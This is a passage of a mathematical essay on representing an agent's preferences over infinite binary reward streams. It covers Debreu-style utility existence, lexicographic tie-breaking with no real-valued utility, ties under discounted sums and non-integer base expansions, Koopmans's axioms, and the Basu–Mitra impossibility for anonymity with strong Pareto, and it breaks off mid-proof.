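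Every continuous preference order on Cantor space has a countable order-dense set. One such set contains, for each finite prefix, a worst stream among those that begin with it. The set is countable because there are countably many finite prefixes. If the agent prefers b to c, then b has a finite prefix such that every stream beginning with it is better than c. The worst stream in the set for that prefix is therefore better than c. It is no better than b, which also begins with that prefix, so it lies between b and c.

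This argument assumes that there is a worst stream among those that start with any given prefix. We can build one entry by entry. At each step, we choose the next entry so that, for every stream that continues with the other entry, some stream that continues with the chosen entry is at least as bad. At least one of the two entries always qualifies. Suppose some stream y with the original prefix were worse than the stream we built. By continuity, our stream would have a prefix whose continuations are all better than y. But our choices ensure that every prefix along the way has a continuation at least as bad as y, so no such y exists.

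Debreu's theorem now gives a utility, but it may not be continuous. For example, let u be 0 for endless 0s and 1 + f(b) for every other stream b. This represents the lexicographic order. But the streams 1000..., 01000..., 001000... get closer and closer to endless 0s while their utilities approach 1 instead of 0, so u is not continuous there. Subtracting 1 from every value above the gap between 0 and 1 fixes this and gives f.

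Other preference orders can produce infinitely many such gaps, and closing them all at once takes more care. Ouwehand recounts that Debreu found an error in the 1954 proof and corrected it ten years later with a result now called the Gap Lemma. By this lemma, any set of real numbers can be respaced, without changing its order, so that every remaining gap has a member of the set at each end. Such gaps are compatible with continuity. For instance, the values of f have a gap between 1/3 and 2/3, but the streams with those values, 0111... and 1000..., are as far apart as two streams in Cantor space can be.

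*Continuous Representations of Preferences by Means of Two Continuous Functions* (2024) states the general result that a continuous preference order has a continuous utility if the space is second countable. A space is second countable if countably many basic regions are enough to build all its open sets, the sets used to define closeness. Cantor space meets this condition because its cylinder sets build all its open sets, and there is only one cylinder set for each finite prefix. Dean's lecture proofs in *Utility Maximization 2* show the converse, that any preference order with a continuous utility is continuous.

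Continuity is sufficient for a preference order to have a real-valued utility, but not necessary. For example, the utility that assigns 1 to the stream of all 1s and 0 to every other stream represents a discontinuous order.

### A preference order with no utility

Suppose an agent ranks streams lexicographically from step 2 on and uses step 1 only to break ties. It prefers 01000... to 10111..., because 1000... ranks above 0111.... It also prefers 11000... to 01000..., because these streams are the same from step 2 on and only the first has a reward at step 1.

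These preferences are complete, since two different streams must differ at step 1 or somewhere after it. They are also transitive. Suppose the agent prefers b to c and c to d. If the part after step 1 gets worse from b to c or from c to d, then b is better than d on that part. If that part is the same in all three streams, the reward at step 1 would have to fall from b to c and again from c to d, which is impossible with only two values.

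The agent also satisfies *strong Pareto*, which requires it to strictly prefer one stream to another if the first is at least as good at every step and better at one or more. If the streams differ after step 1, the better one has a 1 at the first such difference, so the agent prefers it. If they differ only at step 1, the better one has the 1 there, so the agent prefers it by the tie-break.

Yet no real-valued utility represents this preference order. Suppose some utility u did. Let x be any continuation, meaning everything after step 1. The two streams with this continuation are 0x and 1x. The agent prefers 1x, so u(1x) is greater than u(0x), which leaves a gap between the two numbers.

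Gaps that belong to different continuations can't overlap. If y ranks above x in the lexicographic order, then the agent prefers even 0y to 1x. The four utilities are therefore in the order

u(0x) < u(1x) < u(0y) < u(1y),

and the whole gap for x lies below the whole gap for y.

There is a fraction between any two different real numbers, so every gap contains one. We can list all the fractions and assign each continuation the first one on the list that falls in its gap. Different continuations get different fractions because the gaps don't overlap. But a continuation can be any stream, so this would give every stream its own place on a list. Cantor's diagonal argument shows that no such list is possible, so u can't exist.

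Order-density fails for the same reason. The only streams at least as good as 0x and no better than 1x are 0x and 1x, so an order-dense set must contain at least one of them for every x. There are uncountably many sequences x, so no countable set is order-dense.

We can squeeze all the utilities into the range from 0 to 1 without changing their order. Fewer than ten gaps can then be wider than 1/10, fewer than a thousand can be wider than 1/1000, and so on, so only countably many continuations can have a gap of positive width. For all the others, any utility that ranks the continuations correctly must give the stream the same value whether its first reward is 0 or 1.

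### Where continuity fails

The preference order can't be continuous, since it would then have a utility. We can see the failure by comparing 1000... with the following streams:

- 01000...
- 001000...
- 0001000...

The agent prefers any stream with a reward after step 1 to 1000..., which has none. Such a stream can match 0000... for any finite number of steps before its first reward. But the agent prefers 1000... to 0000... itself, since they differ only at step 1. So no finite prefix of 0000... is enough to establish that preference, because a single later reward would reverse it.

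Moving step 1 a finite distance down the order of importance causes no such problem. Suppose that the agent looks first at steps 2, 3 and 4, then at step 1, and then at steps 5, 6 and so on. Its preferences have the continuous utility

2(b2/3 + b3/9 + b4/27 + b1/81 + b5/243 + ...).

If step 1 comes in nth place, its weight is 2/3ⁿ, which shrinks towards 0 as n grows. An agent that looks at step 1 only after all the others would have to give it a positive weight smaller than every 2/3ⁿ, and there is no such real number.

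Shi, Wang and Zhang (2020), in *On the Utility Function Representability of Lexicographic Preferences*, prove a general rule for preferences that compare one attribute at a time. If no two different levels of an attribute are tied, and each attribute has its own utility, the combined preference has a real-valued utility exactly when every attribute except possibly the last has countably many levels. The rule also covers infinitely many attributes, provided that each has countably many levels. The ordinary lexicographic order on streams therefore has a real-valued utility, because each step is an attribute with only two levels. The tie-breaking agent compares two attributes, first the continuation and then the first reward. Its preference has no real-valued utility, because the continuation has uncountably many levels and is not last. If the agent compared the first reward before the continuation,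 it would have the ordinary lexicographic order.

Shi and colleagues explain the rule in terms of room on the number line. There must be space around each utility of a more important attribute for differences in the less important ones. This is possible if the more important attribute has countably many levels. We can, for example, reserve a gap of width 1/2 for the first level, 1/4 for the second, 1/8 for the third and so on, for a total width of 1. If it has uncountably many levels, some of them must have no space.

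### The textbook case of two goods

Economists usually illustrate the problem with two goods that come in real-valued amounts, such as wine and bread. Someone with lexicographic preferences might choose whichever bundle has more wine, however small the difference, and consider bread only when the amounts of wine are equal. *Rethinking Arrow--Debreu* (2025) gives such preferences as the standard example of a complete and transitive ranking that no utility function can represent.

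Dean's proof needs only two amounts of the second good. For each amount a of the first good, u(a, 2) must be greater than u(a, 1), so there is a gap between the two values. Gaps for different amounts of the first good don't overlap, and there are too many for each to contain a different fraction. In the tie-breaking example, the continuation corresponds to the wine and the first reward to the bread.

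In the stream version, every reward is 0 or 1 and there is one reward per step, so the trouble doesn't come from having two goods or from measuring them in real numbers. Varma similarly points out that a real-valued utility can fail to exist even with one good, because pairs of amounts can be coded as single real numbers, which turns a ranking of the pairs into a ranking of the codes. The agent's preferences about that one good would be strange, but still complete and transitive.

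Evidence that people use lexicographic rules doesn't show that they have preferences of this kind. Shi and colleagues cite research in which about two-thirds of participants used such rules to evaluate smartphones. If a shopper compares phones by brand, then by screen size in whole inches, then by price in whole dollars, every attribute has countably many levels, so a utility exists. Even if the shopper measured one attribute with infinite precision, that would rule out a utility only if another attribute came after it.

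### Ranking only the streams that programs can produce

An agent could avoid the tie-breaking problem by ranking fewer streams. *Save the princess* suggests that one way of defining utility over infinite futures would need to be limited to computable streams, those a computer program can print entry by entry. Each program is a finite text, so all programs can be put in a list, and so can the streams they produce.

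Any preference order over a countable set has a real-valued utility. Ouwehand describes the standard construction, which assigns numbers to the streams in the order they are listed. The first stream gets 1/2. A later stream that is tied with an earlier one gets the same number. Otherwise, it gets the number halfway between those of its nearest neighbours among the streams already placed. If it ranks below them all, it gets the number halfway between the lowest one used and 0, and if it ranks above them all, halfway between the highest and 1. A new number is always available because there is a real number between any two different real numbers. The computable streams are countable, so even the tie-breaking agent has a real-valued utility over them.

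An agent may be unable to calculate that utility. To assign a value to a new stream, it must know how the stream ranks against the earlier ones. Sometimes this requires knowing whether two continuations are identical, which no program can always decide.

The restriction to computable streams is also hard to keep when rewards depend on chance. If the rewards come from fair coin flips, each particular stream has probability 0. There are only countably many computable streams, so their probabilities add up to 0 as well. An agent with utilities only for computable streams would almost certainly receive a stream it had not ranked.

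### Must a rational agent have continuous preferences?

If rationality required continuity, the tie-breaking agent would be irrational, and real-valued utility could represent every rational preference on Cantor space. EconPort's *Representation of Preferences by a Utility Function*, part of an online economics handbook, calls continuity "probably the least intuitive property of preferences" but not implausible.

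The usual arguments for completeness and transitivity don't extend to continuity. Someone can exploit an agent with circular preferences by charging it a fee for each swap to something it prefers, until it is back where it started, minus the fees. The tie-breaking agent's preferences aren't circular, so this trick doesn't work on it. It also doesn't turn down free rewards, because it satisfies strong Pareto.

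A better argument for continuity is that real agents have limited time. Mandler treats a lexicographic ranking as a decision procedure in which the agent works through its criteria in order. With a single infinite sequence of criteria, the agent needs only finitely many to tell two different streams apart. If another criterion comes after the whole infinite sequence, the agent may have to get through infinitely many criteria to reach it, which Mandler calls infeasible. The tie-breaking agent has this problem because, to choose between 0x and 1x by reading entries, it must check every later step before looking at step 1.

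But an agent doesn't always have to read the streams. Suppose it can press a button that gives a reward at step 1 and affects nothing later. Because it knows what the button does, it knows that the continuations are identical and can apply the tie-breaker at once. Even where the procedure is infeasible, the agent's preferences could still be reasonable, though it can't always act on them. One could equally well conclude that such an agent shouldn't use a real-valued utility.

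Requiring rational preferences to be continuous would also rule out some that seem reasonable. An agent that cares only about whether it ever receives a reward prefers a stream with a single reward, however late, to endless 0s. This preference is discontinuous because a reward could still follow any finite run of 0s. Real-valued utility can still represent it by assigning 1 to every stream that contains a reward and 0 to the stream that doesn't.

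Whether a preference is continuous depends on which streams count as close. Uyanik and Khan (2021), in *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory*, stress that the word "continuous" has many meanings, which are equivalent only under further mathematical assumptions. The distance in Cantor space suits an agent that learns about its stream one entry at a time. If any two different streams are instead at distance 1, no stream has close neighbours, so every preference order is continuous, including the tie-breaking one. That order still has no utility function, and Debreu's theorem about continuous preferences doesn't apply because this space isn't second countable.

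Mandler's work on goods gives another reason not to require continuity. Some psychologists doubt that people are ever indifferent between two options. But a utility that gives every bundle of two or more goods a different number can't be continuous, so an agent that is never indifferent between such bundles must have discontinuous preferences. With streams, an agent can avoid indifference and still have continuous preferences, because f is continuous and gives no two streams the same value.

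Observing an agent's choices can't settle whether its preferences are continuous either. Suppose we watch the tie-breaking agent make a million choices between pairs of streams. In each pair, the continuations are either identical or first differ at some step. Let n be the latest of those steps. An agent that looks at steps 2 to n, then at step 1, and then at the steps after n would have made the same million choices, but its preferences have a continuous utility. The two agents disagree only about pairs whose continuations first differ after step n. For example, if n is 1,000, the tie-breaking agent gives up a reward at step 1 for a single reward at step 1,001, and the other agent doesn't.

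## Discounted sums: patience and ties

The function f gives every stream a different value, but it amounts to discounting with γ = 1/3, so an agent with this utility weights a reward ten steps away only about 1/59,000 as much as an immediate one. Raising γ makes the agent more patient, but when γ is 1/2 or more, some different streams have the same discounted sum.

### The dividing line at one half

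Take two streams that first differ at step n, where b has a reward and c doesn't. That reward has weight γⁿ⁻¹. Stream c catches up the most if it has a reward at every later step and b has none, which gains it

γⁿ + γⁿ⁺¹ + γⁿ⁺² + ... = γⁿ/(1 − γ).

This is γ/(1 − γ) times the weight of the reward at step n.

If γ is below 1/2, that ratio is below 1, so b always has the higher value. One reward now is worth more than rewards at every later step combined. The discounted sum therefore gives different streams different values and represents the lexicographic order. Agents with γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.4 rank all streams the same way, though they can disagree about gambles.

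If γ = 1/2, the ratio is exactly 1, and c matches b's sum only if all later entries of c are 1 and all later entries of b are 0. The only ties are therefore between 1000... and 0111..., and between the two streams formed by adding the same finite prefix to each, such as 011000... and 010111.... Each prefix gives one such pair, so there are only countably many ties. A stream of fair coin flips has probability 0 of belonging to any of them.

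If γ is above 1/2, later rewards can outweigh an earlier one. The agent prefers 0111... to 1000..., so its ranking is no longer lexicographic. There are also far more ties.

### Values that fill an interval

When γ is at least 1/2, every number from 0 to 1/(1 − γ) is the value of some stream. Rényi (1957) began the systematic study of such sums in *Representations for real numbers and their ergodic properties*. Rényi's *greedy* method finds a stream with any given value in this range. It goes through the steps in order and includes each reward unless that would push the total above the given value.

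Komornik (2011), in *Expansions in Noninteger Bases*, gives a short proof that the method works. If the method rejects infinitely many rewards, then at each rejection the total is short of the target by less than the weight of the rejected reward. These weights shrink to 0, so the total converges to the target. If the method rejects nothing, the total is 1/(1 − γ), and the target can't be higher than that. The only other case, in which the method makes a last rejection and then accepts everything, is impossible. Because γ is at least 1/2, the later rewards are together worth at least as much as the last one rejected, so accepting them all would overshoot the target, which the method never does.

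The proof uses only the facts that the weights shrink to 0 and that no weight exceeds the sum of all the later ones. Komornik credits this more general theorem to Sōichi Kakeya.

With γ = 0.9, streams that start with 0 take every value from 0 to 9, and streams that start with 1 take every value from 1 to 10, so there are ties between the two types at every value from 1 to 9. For example, 1000... has value 1. To build a stream that starts with 0 and has the same value, we apply the greedy method starting at step 2. It places rewards at steps 2, 23 and 63, which bring the total to about 0.9999, and it continues forever.

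At γ = 0.9, two different streams with finitely many rewards never tie, so any tie between different streams must involve one whose rewards continue forever. To see why, suppose two finite-reward streams last differ k steps after they first differ. Dividing the difference in their values by the weight of the first differing step and multiplying by 10ᵏ gives a sum of integers. Every term except the last is a multiple of 10, and the last is 9ᵏ or −9ᵏ, so the sum can't be 0. Near-ties are still common. There are over a million reward patterns for the first 20 steps, all with values between 0 and 9, so at least two must have values within 0.00001 of each other.

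When γ is at least 1/2, checking whether any stream has a given value is easy, since the value only has to lie in the right range. Boker, Henzinger and Otop (2025), in *The Target Discounted-Sum Problem*, find that checking is much harder when γ is below 1/2. At most one stream then has the given value, and no stream has the values that fall in the gaps. They give a method for discount factors of the form 1/n but leave the problem open for fractions in general.

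### Why every continuous utility with these values has ties

One might hope that some other continuous utility could fill an interval without ties. This is impossible, whatever the formula.

Suppose a continuous utility takes every value in an interval. Let A be the set of values of streams that start with 0, and B the set of values of streams that start with 1. Together A and B make up the whole interval, and if no two streams tie, they have no value in common.

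Let a be a value in A and b a value in B, and suppose a < b (otherwise we swap A and B). Let s be the least upper bound of the values in A that are below b. Then A contains s or values arbitrarily close to it. So does B, because b and every value between s and b belong to B.

We can now build a stream that starts with 0 and has the value s. We start with an infinite sequence of streams, possibly with repeats, that start with 0 and have values approaching s. Infinitely many of them agree on the second entry, so we choose that entry and keep only those streams. Infinitely many of the remaining streams agree on the third entry, and we continue in the same way. Every prefix of the resulting stream also begins streams whose values are as close to s as we like, so by continuity the resulting stream has the value s. The same construction gives a stream that starts with 1 and has the value s, so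 the two streams tie.

### The golden ratio

The simplest ties for γ above 1/2 appear when γ + γ² = 1, which makes γ about 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. One reward now is worth exactly as much as rewards at the next two steps together, so 1000... ties with 0110.... We can also replace 100 with 011 anywhere in a stream without changing its value.

Kallós (2016), in *On Some Problems of Expansions Investigated by P. Erdős et al*, describes the stream 100100100..., in which we can replace any or all of the infinitely many blocks without changing the discounted sum. If we write 1 for each block we replace and 0 for each one we leave, every set of choices is itself a stream. So as many streams tie with 100100100... as there are streams altogether.

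The stream 1000... has fewer partners. Replacing its 100 with 011 gives 011000..., and repeating the replacement gives 01011000... and so on. In any of these streams, we can also replace the last 1 and the 0s after it with two 0s followed by endless 1s, which have the same value. This gives 00111..., 0100111... and similar streams. Kallós recounts a proof by Paul Erdős and coauthors that the only other partner is 010101..., so the streams tied with 1000... are countable.

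Erdös, Joó and Komornik (1990), in *Characterization of the unique expansions 1 = ∑ q^{-n_i} and related problems*, describe the highest and lowest of the tied streams in lexicographic order. The highest is the greedy stream. The lowest is the *lazy* stream, which includes a reward only when later rewards could not make up the remaining value without it. A value has only one stream exactly when the greedy and lazy streams are the same. For value 1 at the golden ratio, the greedy stream is 1000... and the lazy one is 00111..., so the agent is indifferent between one reward now and a reward at every step starting two steps from now.

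### Expansions in non-integer bases

Mathematicians usually study these sums as ways of writing numbers. In base 10, the digits after the point have weights 1/10, 1/100, 1/1000 and so on. In base q, where q doesn't have to be a whole number, they have weights 1/q, 1/q², 1/q³ and so on. If q = 1/γ, the number with digits b1 b2 b3 ... after the point is γ times the discounted sum, so two streams tie exactly when they are expansions of the same number in base 1/γ. Smaller discount factors correspond to larger bases.

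de Vries and Komornik, in *Unique Expansions of Real Numbers*, count the numbers with only one expansion in each base, which Glendinning and Sidorov had already done for bases between 1 and 2. The table translates these results into discount factors and adds the case below 1/2.

| Discount factor | Values that belong to only one stream |
|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | Every value that occurs |
| 1/2 | All but countably many |
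| Above 1/2, up to about 0.5595 | Uncountably many, but with total length 0 |
| Above 0.5595 and below 0.618 | Countably infinitely many |
| 0.618 and above | Only 0 and the maximum |

When γ is 0.618 or more, every stream except endless 0s and endless 1s has the same value as some other stream. Komornik, Loreti and Pedicini give a short argument for this in *Multiple Kakeya Expansions*. They start with a stream that has a 0 followed immediately by a 1, and measure all values in units of the weight of the 0's step. They then suppose that no other stream ties with this stream.

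- The rewards after the 0 must be worth less than 1. Otherwise we could change the 0 to a 1 and reduce the later rewards to compensate.
- The rewards missing after the 1 must be worth less than γ. Otherwise we could change the 1 to a 0 and add later rewards to compensate.

The 1 itself is worth γ, so the rewards after it are worth less than 1 − γ. The rewards present and missing after the 1 therefore add up to less than 1. Together they cover every later step, so their sum is γ² + γ³ + ... = γ²/(1 − γ). This is below 1 only if γ + γ² is below 1, so γ must be below about 0.618. The same argument works for a 1 followed by a 0, and every stream that isn't constant contains at least one of these two patterns.

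When γ is above 0.618, ties are even more plentiful. Komornik's survey attributes to Erdős and coauthors the theorem that uncountably many streams share each value strictly between 0 and the maximum. The idea is to leave some steps free and use the others to compensate. Suppose γ = 0.9 and we want a stream worth 5. We can fill in steps 10, 20, 30 and so on however we like. They add less than 0.6, so the other steps have to contribute between 4.4 and 5. Kakeya's theorem shows that they always can, because each remaining weight is no more than the sum of the later remaining ones.

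*The smallest univoque base* (Allaart, 2020) states Sidorov's 2003 theorem that, for every γ strictly between 1/2 and 1, almost every value in the range is shared by uncountably many streams. There are a few exceptions when γ is between 1/2 and 0.618, but their total length is 0.

Ties are also typical among streams generated by coin flips. At γ = 0.9, any stream that contains 011 ties with another stream. If the 0's step has weight 1, changing the 0 to a 1 adds 1 to the sum. The two 1s after it are worth 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, so we can reduce the later rewards by exactly 1. For other values of γ above 1/2, the 0 may have to come before a longer run of 1s. Coin flips eventually produce any finite pattern with probability 1, so the stream they generate ties with another stream with probability 1.

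### Streams with few partners

The stream 101010... ties with no other stream when γ is below 0.618. Take γ = 0.6. After any 0, the remaining rewards are worth 0.6 + 0.6³ + 0.6⁵ + ..., or about 0.94 times that step's weight. Changing the 0 to a 1 adds the step's full weight, so even removing every later reward wouldn't offset it. After any 1, the missing rewards are worth the same 0.94, so adding them all wouldn't offset changing the 1 to a 0. Any other stream must first differ from this one at some 0 or 1, and its later rewards can't make up for that difference.

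For other streams there is a test that de Vries and Komornik attribute essentially to Parry (1960), in *On the β-expansions of real numbers*. Consider the streams with infinitely many rewards that tie with 1000... once we put a 0 in front of them. Let a be the highest of these in lexicographic order. When γ is between 1/2 and 1, a stream has no partner exactly when it meets two conditions:

- after every 0, the rest of the stream ranks below a;
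- after every 1, the rest of the stream ranks below a once we swap its 0s and 1s.

At γ = 0.6, a begins 1100001. The stream 101010... passes the test because both conditions compare 101010... with a, and a has a 1 in the second entry where 101010... has a 0.

An expansion of 1 in base 1/γ is a stream that ties with 1000... when we put a 0 in front of it. Komornik recalls that mathematicians generally believed 1 had infinitely many expansions in every base between 1 and 2, until Erdős, Horváth and Joó found uncountably many bases in which it has only one. For example, at γ ≈ 0.555, the only other stream that ties with 1000... is 0110101010.... Erdős and Joó later showed that, for any positive whole number N, there is a discount factor at which exactly N other streams tie with 1000....

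According to Allaart, Komornik and Loreti discovered the smallest base in which 1 has a unique expansion in 1998. This base is about 1.787, so the largest discount factor at which 1000... has only one partner is about 0.5595. That partner is the Thue–Morse sequence, 0110100110010110.... It starts with 0, and each step appends a copy of the sequence so far with the 0s and 1s swapped, giving 01, 0110, 01101001, and so on.

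### How long a discounting agent will wait

The condition that produces ties also measures patience. Suppose an agent can have one reward now and nothing afterwards, or wait k steps and then receive a reward at every step forever. The delayed stream has value

γᵏ + γᵏ⁺¹ + γᵏ⁺² + ... = γᵏ/(1 − γ),

so the agent prefers to wait as long as this is greater than 1.

| Discount factor | Value of waiting one step for endless rewards | Longest delay the agent prefers to one reward now |
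|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.5 | none |
| 0.5 | 1 | none (a tie at one step) |
| 0.618 | 1.618 | 1 step (a tie at two steps) |
| 0.75 | 3 | 4 steps |
| 0.9 | 9 | 21 steps |
| 0.99 | 99 | 458 steps |
| 0.999 | 999 | 6,904 steps |

At γ = 0.9, an endless run of rewards is worth about 1.09 if it starts after 21 steps but only 0.98 if it starts after 22, compared with 1 for a single immediate reward. If each step is a day, an agent with γ = 0.99 will give up a single reward today for a daily reward forever that starts in 15 months, but not for one that starts in 16. The longest delay the agent will accept grows without limit as γ approaches 1, but it is finite for every γ below 1.

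Any continuous preference order that ranks 1000... above endless 0s has a similar limit. As the delay grows, the delayed stream agrees with endless 0s for longer and longer prefixes, so by continuity the agent must eventually rank the delayed stream below 1000....

Geometric discounting multiplies the weight of a reward by the same factor γ at every step. It can't both give every stream a different value and make an agent prefer waiting even one step for endless rewards to taking a single reward now, because the first requires γ below 1/2 and the second requires γ above 1/2.

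### Other ways to weight the steps

Other patterns of weights can do both. Suppose the first nine steps have the weights

1256, 1128, 1064, 1032, 1016, 1008, 1004, 1002, 1001,

and the later steps have weights 1/3, 1/9, 1/27 and so on. Each of the first nine weights is 1,000 plus a different power of 2, so their total reveals which steps had rewards. For example, a total of 3,273 means three rewards. The remaining 273 is 256 + 16 + 1, so they came at steps 1, 5 and 9.

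Different patterns over the first nine steps therefore have totals at least 1 apart. The later steps add at most 1/2, too little to close that gap, and their weights give different continuations different totals, as in f. So no two streams tie. But an agent with these weights would rather wait seven steps for endless rewards, worth about 2,003, than take a single reward now, worth 1,256. With a longer opening block of the same kind, the agent would wait longer.

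However, avoiding ties limits the agent's patience. Suppose the weights are positive and have a finite sum. If no weight exceeds the sum of the later ones, then by Kakeya's theorem the values fill an interval, so some streams tie. A weighted sum that separates all streams must therefore have a step whose reward outweighs all later rewards combined. The same argument applies to the steps after that one, so there are infinitely many such steps.

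Having only one weight that exceeds the sum of all later weights isn't enough to prevent ties. With weights 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the first weight exceeds the sum of the others, which is about 0.645. But Komornik and colleagues show that each weight from the second on is smaller than the sum of the later ones, and some streams with the same first entry still tie.

### Real indifference or missing information?

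A tie is not a defect if the agent really is indifferent, as someone might be between one reward now and a reward at each of the next two steps.

A tie is a defect if the agent has a preference that the discounted sum leaves out. For example, the agent might rank streams by their discounted sum but, when two sums are equal, prefer the stream with the earlier reward. At γ = 1/2, this rule gives the lexicographic order, which f represents. When γ is above 1/2, no real-valued utility represents the order the rule gives.

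The reason is the same as for the agent that used step 1 only to break ties. Every number from 1 to γ/(1 − γ) is the discounted sum of at least two streams. Each sum at which the agent prefers one of those streams to another would need its own gap on the number line, which has room for only countably many gaps. A discounting agent with γ above 1/2 can therefore have a real-valued utility only if, for all but countably many of these sums, it is indifferent between the streams that share the sum.

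Adjusting γ slightly doesn't eliminate ties. Raising it from 0.618 to 0.62 breaks the tie between 1000... and 0110..., but creates others and widens the interval of shared values.

### Koopmans's axioms

Discounting is convenient, but there is also an argument that certain reasonable preferences require it. The economist Tjalling Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, showed that simple conditions on preferences over endless streams of consumption imply impatience, at least for broad classes of streams. In terms of rewards, the conditions are:

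- Continuity: a real-valued utility exists, and it changes only slightly when the reward at every step changes only slightly.
- Sensitivity: changing the first reward can make a stream better or worse.
- Independence: the ranking of two first rewards doesn't depend on what follows, and the ranking of two continuations doesn't depend on the first reward.
- Stationarity: putting the same reward in front of two streams doesn't change which one is better.
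- Extremes: there is a best stream and a worst one.

These conditions allow some utilities that aren't discounted sums. To get the discounted sum, we also need a stronger form of independence, under which trade-offs between any steps don't depend on the rewards at the other steps. The utility is then a sum with one term for each step.

Stationarity makes the discount factor γ constant. Suppose the agent is indifferent between a reward of 0.8 now and a reward of 1 at the next step. By stationarity, it is also indifferent between 0.8 at step 2 and 1 at step 3, and so on. If utility is proportional to the size of the reward, each step has 0.8 times the weight of the step before. A γ of 1 or more would give an endless stream of rewards an infinite value, so γ must be below 1.

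This argument relies on finely graded rewards. With only 0s and 1s, the axioms don't determine γ. The lexicographic order satisfies all of them, including the stronger form of independence, and the discounted sum represents this order for every γ below 1/2. Koopmans's continuity condition, which differs from continuity on Cantor space, also places no restriction on a utility over binary streams, because two different streams always have a step where their rewards differ by 1.

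Critics of stationarity most often argue that it doesn't describe people accurately. *Intertemporal Choice with Different Short-Term and Long-Term Discount Factors* calls it the main behavioural assumption of constant discounting and points to evidence that people may violate it. For example, someone may prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, but two apples in a year and a day to one in a year. Both choices involve waiting one more day for a second apple, so constant discounting can't explain the reversal. The weights that begin 1256, 1128, 1064 also violate stationarity, because an agent with these weights prefers 0111... to 1000... but reverses that preference if we put nine 0s in front of both streams.

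Independence is harder to defend as a requirement of rationality. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that it rules out complementarity, where a reward at one time affects how much a reward at another time is worth. Suppose the rewards at steps 1 and 2 are the two halves of a film, and seeing one half is worthwhile only if you also see the other. A discounted sum gives the reward at step 1 the same weight whether or not there is one at step 2. Wanting to see the whole film is not irrational, so the axiom is plausible only when each reward already measures everything that matters about its step.

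Pitis also objects to the assumption that utility is bounded over every possible stream, which earlier theorists used to conclude that the discount factor can never exceed 1. Without this assumption, Pitis derives a factor that depends on the agent's situation and action and can sometimes exceed 1, provided there is discounting in the long run. Another objection is that most axiomatic arguments for discounting concern streams the agent is certain to receive, while a learning agent usually chooses between uncertain ones.

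Evidence about how people choose doesn't settle how a rational agent should choose. Pitis cites a 2002 review by Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, which concluded that the discounted utility model "has little empirical support", but replies that people regularly violate other standards of rationality too. The more basic disagreement is about impatience. Koopmans's axioms together imply it, though none is explicitly about it. Anyone who thinks that a reward shouldn't count for less just because it comes later must reject at least one of the axioms.

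## Giving every moment equal weight

Discounting favours early steps. With γ = 0.9, a reward at step 1 has about 2.6 times the weight of one at step 10 and about 34,000 times the weight of one at step 100. An agent that sees no reason for this difference may want its preferences to satisfy *anonymity*, the condition that swapping the rewards of finitely many steps leaves a stream equally good. The streams 1000..., 01000... and 0001000... are then equally good. The agent will probably also want *strong Pareto*, the condition that an extra reward at any step, with no loss elsewhere, makes a stream strictly better.

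No real-valued function on binary streams satisfies both strong Pareto and anonymity, though each is easy to satisfy alone. Every discounted sum satisfies strong Pareto. Dubey and Laguzzi (2021) point out in *Equitable preference relations on infinite utility streams* that a ranking on which all streams tie satisfies anonymity, though it is useless for making decisions.

Together, the two conditions determine how to rank any two streams that differ at only finitely many steps. The stream with more rewards at those steps is better, and if the numbers are equal, the streams tie. For example, 011 is better than 100 when both are followed by the same continuation. Swapping steps 1 and 2 turns 100 into 010, which is equally good, and 011 has the same rewards as 010 plus one more at step 3.

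Anonymity has to be limited to rearrangements of finitely many steps. The streams 101010... and 111010... both contain infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, so an infinite rearrangement can turn one into the other. If the agent had to be indifferent to infinite rearrangements, these streams would tie. But the second has an extra reward at step 2 and is otherwise identical, so strong Pareto ranks it higher, and no ranking could satisfy both conditions.

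### One life or many generations

The steps of a stream can represent moments in one agent's life or successive generations, with 1 for a generation that does well and 0 for one that does badly. In *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, Zame (2007) observes that the mathematics is the same in both cases. Anonymity describes both a perfectly patient agent and a planner who gives all generations equal regard, but the arguments for and against it differ between the two.

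When the rewards go to different generations, the case for anonymity is moral. Zame traces it to utilitarians such as Henry Sidgwick, who held that the date of someone's happiness can't affect its value, and Frank Ramsey, who thought that favouring one generation over another arises "merely from the weakness of the imagination". One objection is that equal weight can require enormous sacrifices. If the first thousand generations could give up their rewards so that 1,001 later generations each got one, anonymity and strong Pareto together would imply that the sacrifice is better. Another objection is that later generations may never exist. That justifies multiplying their rewards by the probability that they will exist, but not giving them less weight if they do.

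For a single life, Ramsey's complaint has less force, because an agent that neglects its own future does no wrong to anyone else. The case for anonymity is that a reward is no better for coming sooner. The main objection is that order can matter. Someone might prefer a life that starts badly and improves to one that starts well and declines, even if both contain the same number of good years. Anonymity rules out this preference when the two lives differ only in that finitely many good and bad years have swapped places. We could try to build the preference for improvement into the rewards, but then a reward would no longer describe only its own step.

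Strong Pareto is hard to reject in a finite life, since it is wasteful to turn down a reward that requires no sacrifice. It is less obvious in an endless life, because an agent that cares only about its long-run rate of reward has no reason to prefer endless 1s to 0111..., even though they contain one more reward. This indifference is harder to defend when each position is a generation, because the missing reward then means that a whole generation does badly when it could have done well without making anyone else worse off. An egalitarian might still object that raising one generation while all the others stay at 0 creates inequality, but preventing the gain would help nobody.

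### The theorem of Basu and Mitra

On Cantor space, no continuous preference order can satisfy both anonymity and strong Pareto. By anonymity, the streams 1000..., 01000..., 001000... and so on are all tied. These streams approach endless 0s, so a continuous preference order would have to rank endless 0s at least as high as any of them, but strong Pareto requires endless 0s to rank lower. The economist Peter Diamond proved a similar result in 1965 for rewards anywhere between 0 and 1, using Koopmans's kind of continuity.

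These results don't rule out every real-valued utility, because a discontinuous preference can still have one. In *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with Intergenerational Equity* (2003), Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that no real-valued function, continuous or not, satisfies both conditions, even when every reward is 0 or 1.

To prove this, suppose that some function u did. List all the fractions strictly between 0 and 1, for example as 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4 and so on. For each real number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the stream with a 1 at step k if the kth fraction is below r, and a 0 otherwise. Let z(r) be the same stream with its first 0 raised to 1. By strong Pareto, u(z(r)) is greater than u(x(r)), so there is a gap between them.

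We now show that gaps for different real numbers don't overlap. Suppose r is less than s. Then x(s) has a reward wherever x(r) does, and infinitely many more, one for each fraction that is at least r and below s. The stream z(r) has only one reward that x(r) lacks, at a step we call m.

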